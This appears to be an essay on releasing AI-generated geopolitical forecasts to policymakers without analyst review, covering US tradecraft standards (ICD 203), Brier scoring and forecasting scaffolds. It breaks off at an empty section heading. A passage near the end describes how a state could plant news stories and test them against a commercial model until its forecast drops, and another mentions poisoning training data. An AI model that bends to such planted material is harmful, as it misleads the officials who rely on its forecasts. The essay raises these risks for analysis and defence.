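# Machine-generated forecasts without human vetting in intelligence analysis

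## Intelligence forecasts and what it means to vet them

Intelligence agencies collect information, much of it secret, and tell their governments what it means. As part of that work, analysts forecast how likely it is that a government will fall or an army will cross a border. Colleagues check the forecast, and the agency sends it to a policymaker, the official or elected leader who receives intelligence and decides what to do. Computer models can now produce similar forecasts, and an agency could pass them on without anyone reading them first.

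Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that a certain state will attack its neighbour within 90 days. Should that number go to the defence minister before an analyst has looked at it? The answer depends largely on what an analyst could catch and on what the agency already knows about the model's record. These are separate considerations, but they are easily confused.

### What agencies forecast, and for whom

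A minister cannot sit in on another country's cabinet meetings or count its missile launchers. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, therefore describes intelligence in *AI and expertise* as a delegation, in which decision-makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" to a service. The sensing produces raw reporting, such as an intercepted phone call, a satellite photograph or an agent's account of a meeting. The sense-making turns this into finished intelligence, which is analysis that the agency has evaluated, written up and released to policymakers.

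The CIA's *The Intelligence Cycle* divides intelligence work into five steps. Policymakers ask a question. Officers gather material from agents, satellites, foreign broadcasts and newspapers. The agency decrypts and translates the material and reduces it to a form analysts can use. Analysts who know the subject then weigh how reliable and relevant each piece is, fit the pieces together and write the product. Finally, the agency delivers it, and the decisions that follow raise new questions. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026) treats sense-making as the core of an analyst's job, in which people form hypotheses, settle competing interpretations and bring dissent into the open. A model can turn a pile of documents into a forecast of "30%" in one step, and the result looks like finished intelligence whether or not anyone has evaluated the evidence.

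The products differ in who reads them and how quickly they are prepared. The Belfer Center's *Intelligence Basics*, a 2009 memo for American lawmakers, lists the best known. The President's Daily Brief goes to the president. In 2009, several hundred senior people in the executive branch and Congress also received a daily CIA review, and the defence secretary and the secretary of state each had a separate daily product. National Intelligence Estimates often take a longer view and draw on the whole intelligence community, meaning all the US government's intelligence agencies. A 90-day attack forecast could appear in any of these products, and an analyst checking it for tomorrow's brief would have far less time than one working on an estimate.

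Most such forecasts stay secret, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, publishes a set of them every year. Its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) looks mainly at the year ahead and expresses likelihood in words. Hardship in Cuba and Haiti "almost certainly will continue in 2026", and foreign perceptions of strict American border enforcement will "probably" keep deterring migrants. A few forecasts look further ahead. When the director, Tulsi Gabbard, presented the assessment to the Senate, she forecast that the missile threat to the American homeland would grow from more than 3,000 missiles to more than 16,000 by 2035, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026).

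The same assessment contains a judgment close to the minister's question. The Arms Control Association, in *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), reported its finding that China does not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. This is not quite a probability of attack, because plans change and states sometimes enter wars they had not planned. According to a Danish military intelligence report that the Kyiv Independent described in *Russia may find opportunity to launch large scale war on Europe*, Russia might be able to fight a neighbouring country within six months if it could move forces out of Ukraine. That is a conditional claim about capability. Other forecasts are too vague to check later. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Assessment of the hybrid threat to Denmark* (2025) calls it "highly likely" that the hybrid threat from Russia to NATO, meaning hostile acts short of armed conflict, will increase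 in the coming years, but it gives no deadline and no measure of "increase".

The model gives a 30% chance of an attack within 90 days. If someone has defined what counts as an attack, including whether a border skirmish does, anyone can check after 90 days whether one occurred.

Researchers have pressed the agencies to write more of their forecasts this way. In a volume from the National Academies, the psychologist Barbara Mellers argued that numbers from the whole probability scale are the easiest way to convey uncertainty clearly. She drew on four forecasting tournaments sponsored between 2011 and 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the agencies' research arm. Five research teams gathered forecasts on the same checkable questions. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, are more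 cautious. They count preparing forecasts among an analyst's principal functions, and they want formal forecasting methods to supplement the existing craft rather than replace it.

### Two kinds of machine forecaster

A statistical model uses records of past events, such as monthly counts of armed clashes, to learn which conditions tended to come before the event being forecast. It then applies that pattern to the latest figures and returns a probability.

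A language model takes a question and a set of documents as text and writes reasoning that ends in a probability. It can attempt questions for which nobody has assembled a table of data.

Researchers have tried both kinds on geopolitical questions, and *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) analyses data on each. *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark for event forecasting, includes the instructions its researchers use to ask a language model for a forecast. They give the model a question, a possible outcome and a list of evidence up to a cut-off date. They tell it to rely strictly on that evidence, to weigh how each part shifts the likelihood, and to finish a short explanation with a probability between 0% and 100%. When they have no evidence to supply, they write "N/A" in its place and still ask for a probability. A 30% based on forty reports can therefore look the same as a 30% based on none, although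 someone who reads the explanation might notice the difference.

### Checking one forecast and testing a forecaster

Vetting, or item review, means that a person checks a particular output before the agency releases it. System testing means measuring how a model performs over many outputs, before or during use, without checking each one. A forecast is unvetted if it reaches its reader without item review, even if the model behind it has an excellent record.

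Reviewing a forecast and testing the model catch different errors. An analyst who reviews the 30% forecast might notice that the model counted one story five times because five newspapers reprinted it, or mistook a yearly exercise for a mobilisation. She may also know of a secret report that the model never had. But she will struggle to tell by inspection whether 30% should have been 20%. The outcome will not settle that either, since a 30% forecast is consistent with both an attack and no attack. Testing the model on 500 questions can show whether the events it rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time. However, a model can do well on that test and still produce a forecast that rests on a story counted five times.

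Agencies have tended to rely on review. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman write, from experience rather than a survey, that many people in the intelligence community resist rigorous measurement of forecast accuracy and prefer to evaluate analyses by critical review. *Improving Intelligence Analysis With Decision Science* recommends that the community monitor its forecasts regularly and quantitatively, which suggests that this was not already routine. ODNI does evaluate hundreds of finished products against the analytic standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which include accuracy, but rating a report against a standard differs from scoring hundreds of dated probabilities.

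Language models are easier to test than analysts. A model can answer 500 old questions in an afternoon, which no team of analysts will do. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) highlights a problem with using old questions, temporal leakage, in which information from after the forecast date gets into the test and the model may simply be recalling the outcome. To address this, the study used a conflict that began after all of its models had been trained.

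A test of unvetted forecasts also has to prevent people from influencing the models' answers. ForecastBench, a running comparison of human and language-model forecasters, gave its human participants seven days to answer but gave the language models their questions only 24 hours before the deadline. *The hybrid confirmation tree* explains that the shorter window was meant to leave nobody time to steer the models by hand. The scores therefore show how a model performs alone, not how it would perform with an analyst correcting it, which is what an agency that reviews every item would need to know.

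### Four ways to put a model to work

In the most conservative arrangement, the analyst does the writing and uses the model as an aid. She sees the model's 30%, looks at what drove it, perhaps decides that 20% is a better estimate, and signs her own assessment. The CIA's announced plans largely fit this arrangement. *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* (The Decoder, April 2026) reports that the assistants are meant to help analysts draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, and that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, stressed that people will keep making the important decisions.

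A model can also write a draft for an analyst to approve. *The Analytic Edge*, a brief from the think tank CSIS from about 2020, proposed a similar arrangement for daily updates on conflict zones, many of which only summarise press reports. Software would draft the summary, and an analyst would update it and add context. How much the approval means depends on how carefully the analyst checks the draft. An analyst who approves sixty drafts in a morning has vetted them in name, but may not have checked them closely.

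The same CSIS brief went further on forecasting, suggesting that advanced open-source tools (those working from publicly or commercially available information) could supplement or even replace analysts in long-range political and economic forecasting, where it thought the agencies' record was mixed. If the machine replaces the analyst, an agency may let a tested model release its forecasts without reviewing each one, so the minister gets the 30% directly. People still choose which questions the model may answer, score its forecasts, and withdraw it if its score gets worse.

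An untested model's answer can also go straight to the reader. An agency could allow this through carelessness, but it can happen without an agency if a minister's aide types the question into a commercial chatbot and reads the answer aloud.

Machine output is unvetted in the sense used here only if it comes from a tested model and is released without review of each item, or if it is an untested answer that goes straight to the reader. Who wrote a product is a separate question. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) concerned the authorship of a machine-written CIA product. A person may still have read such a report before release, and it need not contain a forecast. The arguments for releasing a tested model's forecasts also do not support the aide with the chatbot, because they rest on a record that the aide does not have.

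### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is one way to score such a record. It measures how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the model gave a 30% chance to each of 100 events and about 30 occurred, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 12 occurred, its probabilities were too high. Luck alone will commonly move the count by four or five in either direction, so 26 or 34 would be no cause for concern. With only ten forecasts, anything from one event to five would be unremarkable, and the agency would learn very little from the test.

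The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average, and lower is better. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

Squaring has a useful consequence. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.6 and a forecaster says 0.8, perhaps to sound decisive. Six times in ten the score will be 0.04 and four times in ten it will be 0.64, which averages 0.28. Had the forecaster said 0.6, the scores would have been 0.16 and 0.36, for an average of 0.24. In general, if the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

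p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

No forecaster can avoid the term p(1 − p), because the event really is uncertain. The term (f − p)² penalizes any forecast f that differs from the true chance p. In this example, exaggeration adds a penalty of 0.04, enough to make the forecaster score worse than someone who always says 0.5.

Converting probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts discards the degree of confidence. *The hybrid confirmation tree* does this for its own purposes, so probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 count as the same forecast. A minister deciding whether to recall troops from leave would want to know which of the two probabilities was forecast.

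A forecaster can be well calibrated without being very informative. Suppose there are 100 questions and the event occurs on ten of them. One forecaster gives a probability of 0.1 every time, is perfectly calibrated, and gets a Brier score of 0.09. Another gives 0.5 on twenty questions, which include all ten events, and 0 on the other eighty. The second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but gets a better score of 0.05 and shows the reader which twenty questions to watch.

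Scores depend on the questions as well as on the forecaster, which is a problem for the minister's case. Attacks by one state on another are rare, so a model's record on them builds up slowly. A tester who wants hundreds of results soon has to include questions about elections, prices and parliamentary votes, and must then judge separately whether skill at those carries over to war. Scores on attacks alone can also mislead. If 1% of the possible attacks on a list take place, a model that answers 1% to every question will score about 0.01, which looks excellent even though the model gave no warning of the attacks that happened.

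## How analysts' forecasts are reviewed before policymakers see them

Suppose an analyst at an American agency, rather than a model, produces the 30% forecast for the secretary of defence. Before she can send it to him, she has to put it in prescribed words, cite her sources, satisfy her colleagues and supervisors, and often negotiate the text with other agencies. Months later, an evaluator may grade the finished product. This process takes a lot of effort, but very little of it tests whether 30% was the right number.

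### What the directive requires

The present rules stem from a 2004 law that made evaluation of analysts' tradecraft, meaning their working methods, compulsory. Congress passed it in response to the 9/11 attacks and the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, whose main conclusions were wrong. According to a National Intelligence University paper on confidence statements, the Iraq estimate was among those that used the language of confidence without explaining it. ODNI wrote the tradecraft standards into ICD 203 in 2007 and issued a new version in 2015.

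That version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains five general standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and informed by all available sources, and it must follow nine tradecraft standards. In shortened form, an analytic product must:

1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in its major judgments;
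3. distinguish the underlying intelligence from the analyst's assumptions and judgments;
4. analyse alternatives;
5. show its relevance to the reader and address implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how its judgments have changed, or why they have not;
8. make accurate judgments and assessments;
9. use visual information where appropriate.

ODNI made technical amendments to the directive in 2022 and 2023. They dealt with annual training and the ombuds, the official who hears analysts' complaints, and did not change the nine standards. In April 2026, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed the directive, under a notice that the agencies' policies were being reviewed for compliance with executive direction.

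Under a newer directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, staff remain responsible and accountable for analysis that draws on AI. The directive also requires agencies, where relevant, to design and deploy their AI so that staff can follow ICD 203. It takes its minimum risk practices from a 2024 national security memorandum, which President Trump rescinded and replaced in June 2026, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026).

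ICD 203 sets standards for finished products and makes the head of each agency responsible for the agency's products. It does not list who has to read a draft before release. Agencies review drafts under their own procedures. An agency lawyer could therefore argue that ICD 203 does not forbid releasing a forecast that no analyst has read, as long as the forecast meets the standards, although they are hard to meet.

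### Putting the probability into words

The second standard governs how the analyst writes down her 30%. She must choose a term from a fixed seven-step scale, which has two sets of terms. Britain has a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, which the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment in the Cabinet Office maintains.

| American terms (ICD 203) | Range | Nearest British term | Range |
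|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | remote chance | 0–5% |
| very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | 25–35% |
| roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| likely / probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | 55–75% |
| very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | 80–90% |
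| almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | 95–100% |

On both scales, 30% is "unlikely". The American ranges share endpoints, so a 20% forecast could be "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British ranges have gaps, so an analyst whose estimate is 22% has to move it up or down to fit a term.

Each word covers a range wide enough to include differences that might matter to a reader. An American analyst would use "unlikely" for both a 22% and a 44% chance of attack. If the secretary takes "unlikely" to mean the middle of the range, 32.5%, he is off by 10.5 points in the first case and 11.5 in the second, and the expected Brier score rises by about 0.011 and 0.013. The average penalty is small, but he might well call up reserves at 44% and not at 22%. Mellers, in the National Academies volume, questioned whether a seven-point scale offers enough distinctions. Perry World House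 (2022), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recommended using explicit percentages and writing probabilities into the tradecraft guidelines. ICD 203 does not forbid adding "30%" after "unlikely", but the number alone would not satisfy the rule.

Besides judging how likely an event is, the analyst has to state her confidence in that judgment, based on the evidence and logic behind it and her grasp of the subject. Under ODNI's rule, she may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. She could write: "An attack within 90 days is unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgment because our latest reporting on the army's orders is four weeks old." If she wrote instead that she had "low confidence that an attack is unlikely", a hurried reader might think she expected an attack.

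Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences does not entirely remove the confusion between them. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* examines the agencies' explanation of their terms and complains that they introduce "confidence" in one sense and then use it differently in the text. It also points out that a statement of confidence makes sense only alongside a statement of likelihood. The distinction matters for a model's 30% forecast, which deserves much less confidence if it is not based on any reports.

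### Sources, colleagues and supervisors

The next check is on sources. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or ICD 206, requires sourcing information in nearly every version of a covered product that leaves the agency. Citations let a reader trace a claim. Source descriptors give the factors that affect a source's quality, such as whether an agent had direct access to the meeting he described, his motive for describing it, and whether an adversary might have planted the story. A summary statement gives the strengths and weaknesses of the whole source base and identifies the most important sources. An analyst who does this carefully should notice if five newspaper stories all trace back to one press agency. According to Federal News Network, ODNI added a standard in December 2024 for citing publicly and commercially available information, including services that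 use AI.

Colleagues and supervisors then read the draft. Suppose it contains the sentence "The army is preparing to attack," and a colleague asks which part of this came from the sources. The sources reported only that three brigades had moved towards the border and that military hospitals had recalled their reserve doctors. The analyst inferred that the army was preparing to attack, and under the third standard she has to separate that inference from the reports. If it depends on an assumption, such as that no general would recall doctors for an exercise, she has to state the assumption and explain what follows if it is wrong.

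The colleague may then ask about the exercise. The fourth standard requires analysts to identify and assess plausible alternatives, particularly when a judgment is very uncertain or an improbable event would have grave effects. Analysts can do this with structured analytic techniques, which lay out their reasoning so that others can challenge it. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, for example, the analyst lists several explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. The brigades are consistent with both an exercise and an attack, so they do little to distinguish the two. The doctors may be more useful evidence, unless the army also recalled its doctors last year.

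A supervisor also considers whether the product will reach the secretary before he decides about troop deployments, and whether it departs from the agency's earlier judgments. If the agency called an attack "very unlikely" last month and the new product gives a different likelihood, the seventh standard requires the analyst to say that the judgment has changed and explain what information or reasoning changed it.

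These readers can improve a forecast. If the doctors did come back for last year's exercise, the analyst may well lower the forecast from 30% to 20%.

### Coordination and dissent

Other agencies also review many judgments, most formally in a National Intelligence Estimate. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, described the procedure in a note to its 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. A senior officer circulates the questions the estimate should answer. One or more analysts write a draft, the council criticises it, and agency representatives go through the text line by line. The officers who run human sources check that the draft does not rely on anyone they have since come to distrust. Finally, the agency heads review the estimate together.

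Coordination between agencies should catch problems that one agency cannot see alone. For example, an analyst's best source may be someone another service dropped for inventing reports. But an analyst who gets machine-generated correlations in seconds may still wait hours or days for coordination, source validation and approval, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*.

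Coordination between agencies can also blur a forecast. Suppose three agencies put the chance of an attack at 10%, 30% and 50%. They could agree on "unlikely", which fits the average, and policymakers would never learn that one agency thought an attack was as likely as not. ICD 203 addresses this by requiring that significant differences between agencies be fully considered and brought to the reader's attention. The effect of a reported disagreement still depends on the reader. In the 2002 Iraq estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The bureau was right, but its printed dissent did not change the policy.

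The British process favours a single view more than the American one does. Cabinet Office staff draft an assessment, experts from the interested departments and agencies discuss it, and the Joint Intelligence Committee, made up of senior officials from those bodies, approves it. The committee traditionally looks for wording that all its members can accept, whereas American estimates are more likely to include a footnote from an agency that disagrees. Ministers get a clearer message as a result, but they may not see the disagreement behind it.

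### Release and grading

Once the agency approves the product, the secretary can read and act on it. Evaluation comes afterwards. A deputy director at ODNI periodically reviews products from across the agencies, gives the agencies the rating criteria and reports the findings to Congress. Each agency must also evaluate its own products against the standards and report on this every year. An analyst who believes that a manager has distorted a judgment for political reasons can complain inside her own agency and, if that fails or would expose her, to ODNI's ombuds.

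Such an evaluation can come years later and in a hostile climate. In 2017 the agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 American election. It recorded that the CIA and the FBI had high confidence in one judgment about Russia's aims, while the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence. The CIA reviewed the assessment in 2025 under a director appointed by President Trump. According to *Tulsi Gabbard abandoned intelligence standards with Obama treason allegation* (2025), an opinion piece in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the reviewers had some concerns about speed and sourcing but found the assessment consistent with ICD 203.

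The standards do less to protect the people who apply them. Just Security's *Trump Administration Politicized Intelligence* reports that in 2025 Gabbard dismissed the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council and his deputy within days of the public release of a disputed assessment, which stayed on the record. Her deputy chief of staff accused the two officials of politicising intelligence.

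### Form and accuracy

One might object that these reviews reward a well-made document more than a correct one. On the day of release, a grader can check whether a product cites its sources and considers an alternative, but not whether a predicted attack will happen. Even the eighth standard, on accuracy, requires the most accurate judgment possible given the information available, and wording clear enough to check later. An analyst can meet both requirements and still be wrong. McMahon, whose paper on AI is discussed below, credits Welton Chang, an earlier writer on intelligence, with separating adherence to the standards from analytic performance.

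The grading has its own critics. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, could find no public copy of the document that describes the rating scale ODNI uses for it, and questioned the scale's efficiency and its treatment of expertise. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, which supports keeping the standards and modernising them, warns that tradecraft can become a "performative" exercise with little connection to the mission. It notes that the rules for formatting endnotes are nearly as detailed as a publisher's style manual. The warning is an opinion without measurements to support it, but it fits the reluctance to score forecasts that Lehner and his colleagues described from experience.

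The best-known published evidence on analysts' accuracy comes from *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, in which David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. Stated probabilities matched the frequency of events quite closely, and the analysts were also good at telling the events that would happen from those that would not. Senior analysts did this better than junior ones, and both groups did better on easier questions.

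Most of the remaining error was underconfidence. An underconfident analyst might assign an 80% probability to events that occur 90% of the time. The Canadian analysts were more underconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, and more so on forecasts that mattered more to policy. One plausible explanation is that they did not want to be confidently wrong in front of a minister, though the scores alone cannot establish their motive.

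These results weaken the objection but do not refute it. Analysts in a professional organisation produced accurate forecasts, which suggests that a concern for form does not prevent accuracy. But Mandel and Barnes had no matching set of unreviewed forecasts, so they could not measure how much review contributed. They also found an error that reviewers reading one report at a time would probably never notice, because an 80% that should have been 90% looks reasonable. The pattern appeared only when they scored the forecasts together, and they could then remove much of it by adjusting the probabilities with a formula. The Canadian result also may not apply to the American agencies, which face different questions and have published much less about their own scores.

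Mellers argued in the National Academies volume that the agencies cannot tell whether new analytic tools or training methods help unless they have a numerical measure of accuracy. An agency that wants to compare a model with its analysts therefore needs accuracy scores for both.

### Fitting scored forecasts into analysts' work

The agencies have tried to add scored forecasts to their work before. From 2010 to 2020, they sponsored crowd forecasting, in which many people submit probabilities on the same question. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, conclude that the agencies struggled to bring the results into their analytic products. A plausible reason is that a crowd's forecast comes without a source summary, a list of assumptions or an author who can defend it in a coordination meeting.

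In a May 2026 RAND paper, Stebbins and colleagues propose fitting forecasting into the methods that analysts already use, such as scenario planning and red-team analysis, in which colleagues argue as the adversary would. They argue that three habits of good forecasters (reasoning in probabilities, putting numbers on uncertainty and designing questions carefully) complement the principles in the directives.

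For the attack, a scenario exercise might produce three routes to war, one of which begins with the state closing its airspace. The analysts then ask forecasters whether the state will close its airspace to civilian flights before 1 March. The forecasters give probabilities and update them, and the agency scores their answers on 1 March. The analysts keep their account of how a war might start and get an early indication of whether events are following it. They also build a track record, which ordinary grading does not give them.

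Agencies should find this easier to accept than a method that competes with their own. But when forecasters and analysts disagree, someone still has to decide which view the secretary sees. For example, the scored forecast might be 30% while the analyst considers the event "very unlikely".

### A machine forecast against the nine standards

The next step is to apply the same standards to the model's 30%. McMahon (2024) attempted part of this exercise in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*. McMahon, a senior intelligence analyst in the American government, wrote the paper as a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center. He chose the third and fourth standards because they are the easiest to test with a simple AI tool and a sample set of documents. The paper describes what a tool would have to do and recommends an experiment, but reports no results.

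McMahon illustrates the third standard with a surveillance team following a suspected spy. The team reports that he drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. A tool that summarises this as "the subject drove evasively" presents a judgment as fact. McMahon would require the tool to quote and cite the original reports so that an analyst can check them. It could then add that such driving may indicate an attempt to shake off surveillance, if it also cited a source for that. If a later report showed that someone else was driving, the tool would have to revise its finding.

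The fourth standard would require the tool to offer another plausible explanation, state the assumptions behind it and explain why it is weaker than the main one. McMahon thinks AI tools "may well be able to meet these standards". He is probably right about the written text, since language models produce facts, assumptions and alternatives under separate headings on request.

A forecast could appear to meet the third and fourth standards even if its explanation had little to do with the number. A language model might write that it weighed the possibility of an exercise and settled on 30%, when it might have returned 30% without writing that explanation. McMahon cites a principle from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government laboratory, that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. Analysts can violate this principle too,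 because people often find reasons after reaching their conclusions. A model meets the two standards only in appearance until someone tests whether its explanation reflects how it reached the forecast. Unlike with an analyst, the agency can do this by deleting the reports about the exercise, asking the question again and seeing whether the forecast changes.

The seventh standard is similar. Software can easily record that the forecast rose from 20% to 30% overnight and list the reports that arrived during that time. As before, finding out which reports caused the rise requires rerunning the model without them.

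A model can meet other standards more easily. For the ninth, it can chart its forecasts over time, although The Cipher Brief's reform essay warns that polished visuals can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports. For the sixth, it can write clear and orderly prose, and a person can check whether the argument is coherent. For the eighth, a forecast of a 30% chance of a defined attack within 90 days gives the likelihood, timing and nature of the event more exactly than most analysts' prose does. Checking whether the model's forecasts are accurate requires system testing.

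A model can meet part of the first standard by citing its documents and repeating the source descriptors that human officers have written. It cannot independently find out that an agent lied about being present, although it may detect that two of his reports conflict. Describing methods is also difficult. McMahon suggests that the word "methodologies" in ICD 203 is broad enough to cover a note on how AI contributed to a product, but he adds that an analyst may not know where AI shaped the material she received. The reform essay in The Cipher Brief goes further and proposes that products record the data given to the AI, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a particular model. The American rules on AI products govern labels that tell readers a machine was involved.

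A model can supply the likelihood that the second standard requires. It can also print "moderate confidence" beneath its 30%, but under ICD 203 those words describe an analyst's view of her evidence and her understanding of the topic. An agency could instead base the confidence level on things it can measure, such as the number of independent reports, the spread of answers when the model runs twenty times, and the model's past score on similar questions. This might be more informative than an analyst's "moderate", but the secretary would need to know that "confidence" now meant something different.

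To meet the fifth standard, someone has to tell the model what the secretary is deciding. A forecast of an attack within 90 days doesn't help him much if the ships he might send need 120 days to arrive.

Other parts of ICD 203 assume a human author. The general standard of objectivity requires analysts to be aware of their own assumptions and reasoning. Under the eighth tradecraft standard, readers should receive the message the analyst intended to send. When agencies disagree, each needs a person who can defend a position, hear the other side and perhaps give way. A model can generate text that resembles all of this, but nobody can later hold it accountable for what it wrote.

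McMahon therefore wants analysts to remain responsible, and he proposes new wording for ICD 203 that would require those who use generative AI to rely on independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He also proposes a standing working group on AI and the standards, and two expert committees that would imagine an intelligence failure involving an AI tool and work backwards to its causes. He is concerned partly because people who work with AI sometimes let the tool's output replace their own judgment. Whether an analyst's review improves a model's forecast is a separate, empirical question.

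Under his wording, an analyst who forwarded the 30% forecast without reading it would break the rule. If the model sent its forecast straight to the secretary, the rule would not apply, because no analyst would be involved. ODNI's AI directive keeps staff accountable for analysis derived from AI, so responsibility would presumably fall on the official who approved the model for that use. That official could show the secretary how the model had scored on its last 500 questions, but would have to investigate before explaining why this forecast was 30% rather than 10%.

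## How a machine forecast is made and how accurate it has been

To explain the 30% forecast, an official would need to reconstruct how the model arrived at it. A language model alone can return a probability in seconds, but the systems with the best records run the model inside a program called a scaffold, which makes it search for evidence, answer several times and adjust the result. Errors can enter at every step, and most of them can't be detected from the final number.

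### Fixing the question

The secretary wants to know whether state A is about to attack state B, but a forecaster needs a narrower question, such as "Will A's armed forces kill at least 25 people inside B between 1 December and 28 February?" The question also needs a resolution rule for settling the answer on 1 March, which might name two press agencies whose death counts will be used. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for people and for automated forecasters (bots), gives its own bots the question, some background, the resolution criteria and any fine print.

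An ambiguous question can go unnoticed despite all of this. If the rule does not mention a militia that A arms and directs, a model that counts the militia's attacks might answer 45% and one that ignores them might answer 30%, but the secretary would see only the number. Bots also make cruder mistakes. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, notes repeated complaints from bot makers that their systems treated open questions as settled and answered with near certainty. One bot lost 80 points on a single question because it made a mistake with units.

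A founder of the forecasting firm Mantic says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that models can both write and answer forecasting questions. Having models write the questions would save analysts time, but someone would still have to know whether the secretary cares about 25 deaths, one death or a naval blockade.

### Searching for evidence

The scaffold then has the model search for material. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds and similar infections in America would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had read 16 websites and started three subagents (further copies of a model, each working on part of the question). After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%.

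Search seems to matter more than almost any other part of the scaffold. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one such system, calls it arguably the most critical component. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the system's Brier score became 3.6 times worse when the developers removed search in a live test. The choice of search service matters much less. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* describe eleven bots that used the same model with different search set-ups and got scores too close to tell apart.

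A model can also read sources that an analyst would never get to. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen describes its system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitoring Vatican newsletters for another. He adds that such systems sometimes cannot open web pages that people can read easily. A forecast may therefore leave out an obvious source, and a reader cannot tell this from the number alone.

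False material is a worse problem, particularly if someone planted it. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) argues that the more states depend on models for analysis, the more their adversaries gain by poisoning training data or attacking the models directly. It also points out that models make false information cheaper to produce, although they may offset this by improving analysis.

State A might place stories about a routine winter exercise on a dozen local news sites. A model that retrieved six of them could lower its forecast from 30% to 15%. If the agency relies on a commercial model and a commercial news search, A could test the deception beforehand by buying access to both, asking the question the agency is likely to ask, and rewriting its stories until the forecast drops. The same stories might fool an analyst, but A cannot question her repeatedly to find the version that works. Tournament scores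 provide little evidence about this danger, because few people have much to gain by deceiving a bot on tournament questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver.

### From a base rate to a probability

Good forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often similar situations led to the event in the past. Suppose the model finds 40 occasions on which a state massed troops on a neighbour's border, and an attack followed within 90 days on eight of them. The base rate is 20%. If the model instead counts every pair of neighbouring states in every 90-day period, the rate falls far below 1%. If it counts only the cases in which the army also recalled its reserve doctors, it might find two attacks in three cases, a rate of 67% based on very little data. All three rates are correct, so a reviewer who checks only the arithmetic won't notice if the model has chosen a poor set of cases.

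In a survey after the autumn 2025 Metaculus tournament, 40% of the top 15 prizewinning bot makers said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half of the winners. This is only a correlation in self-reported data, but it fits the usual advice to use base rates. Base rates mislead when the present differs from the past. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of AI progress, which top human and machine forecasters have underestimated year after year. Base rates could also mislead in a war fought with new weapons.

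The model then reasons from the base rate to an answer. Metaculus instructs its bots to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. It also reminds them that the world usually changes slowly. For the attack, the model might write that 90 days remain, that there is currently peace, that the brigades could go home after an exercise, and that a border incident could give A a pretext. It then gives a probability of 30%.

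Such reasoning can look careful and still contain a mistake about probability. For example, a model might list four things that must happen before an attack, give each a 75% chance, and multiply them to get 32%. That calculation is correct only if the four are independent. But a president who has decided on war will make all four happen, so the true figure could be as high as 75%. Telling the Future lists errors in applying probability among the flaws that remain in these systems, along with overconfidence and missed connections.

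The model may also invent a source. *Multimedia and Visual Analytics in the Agentic Era* (2025) warns that models can give plausible but false answers, rush to a solution and lose track of their instructions as the material grows. An agency that releases forecasts without reviewing each one could use software to confirm that every cited report exists, but it would be harder to catch a real report that does not support the claim.

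### Drawing and combining several answers

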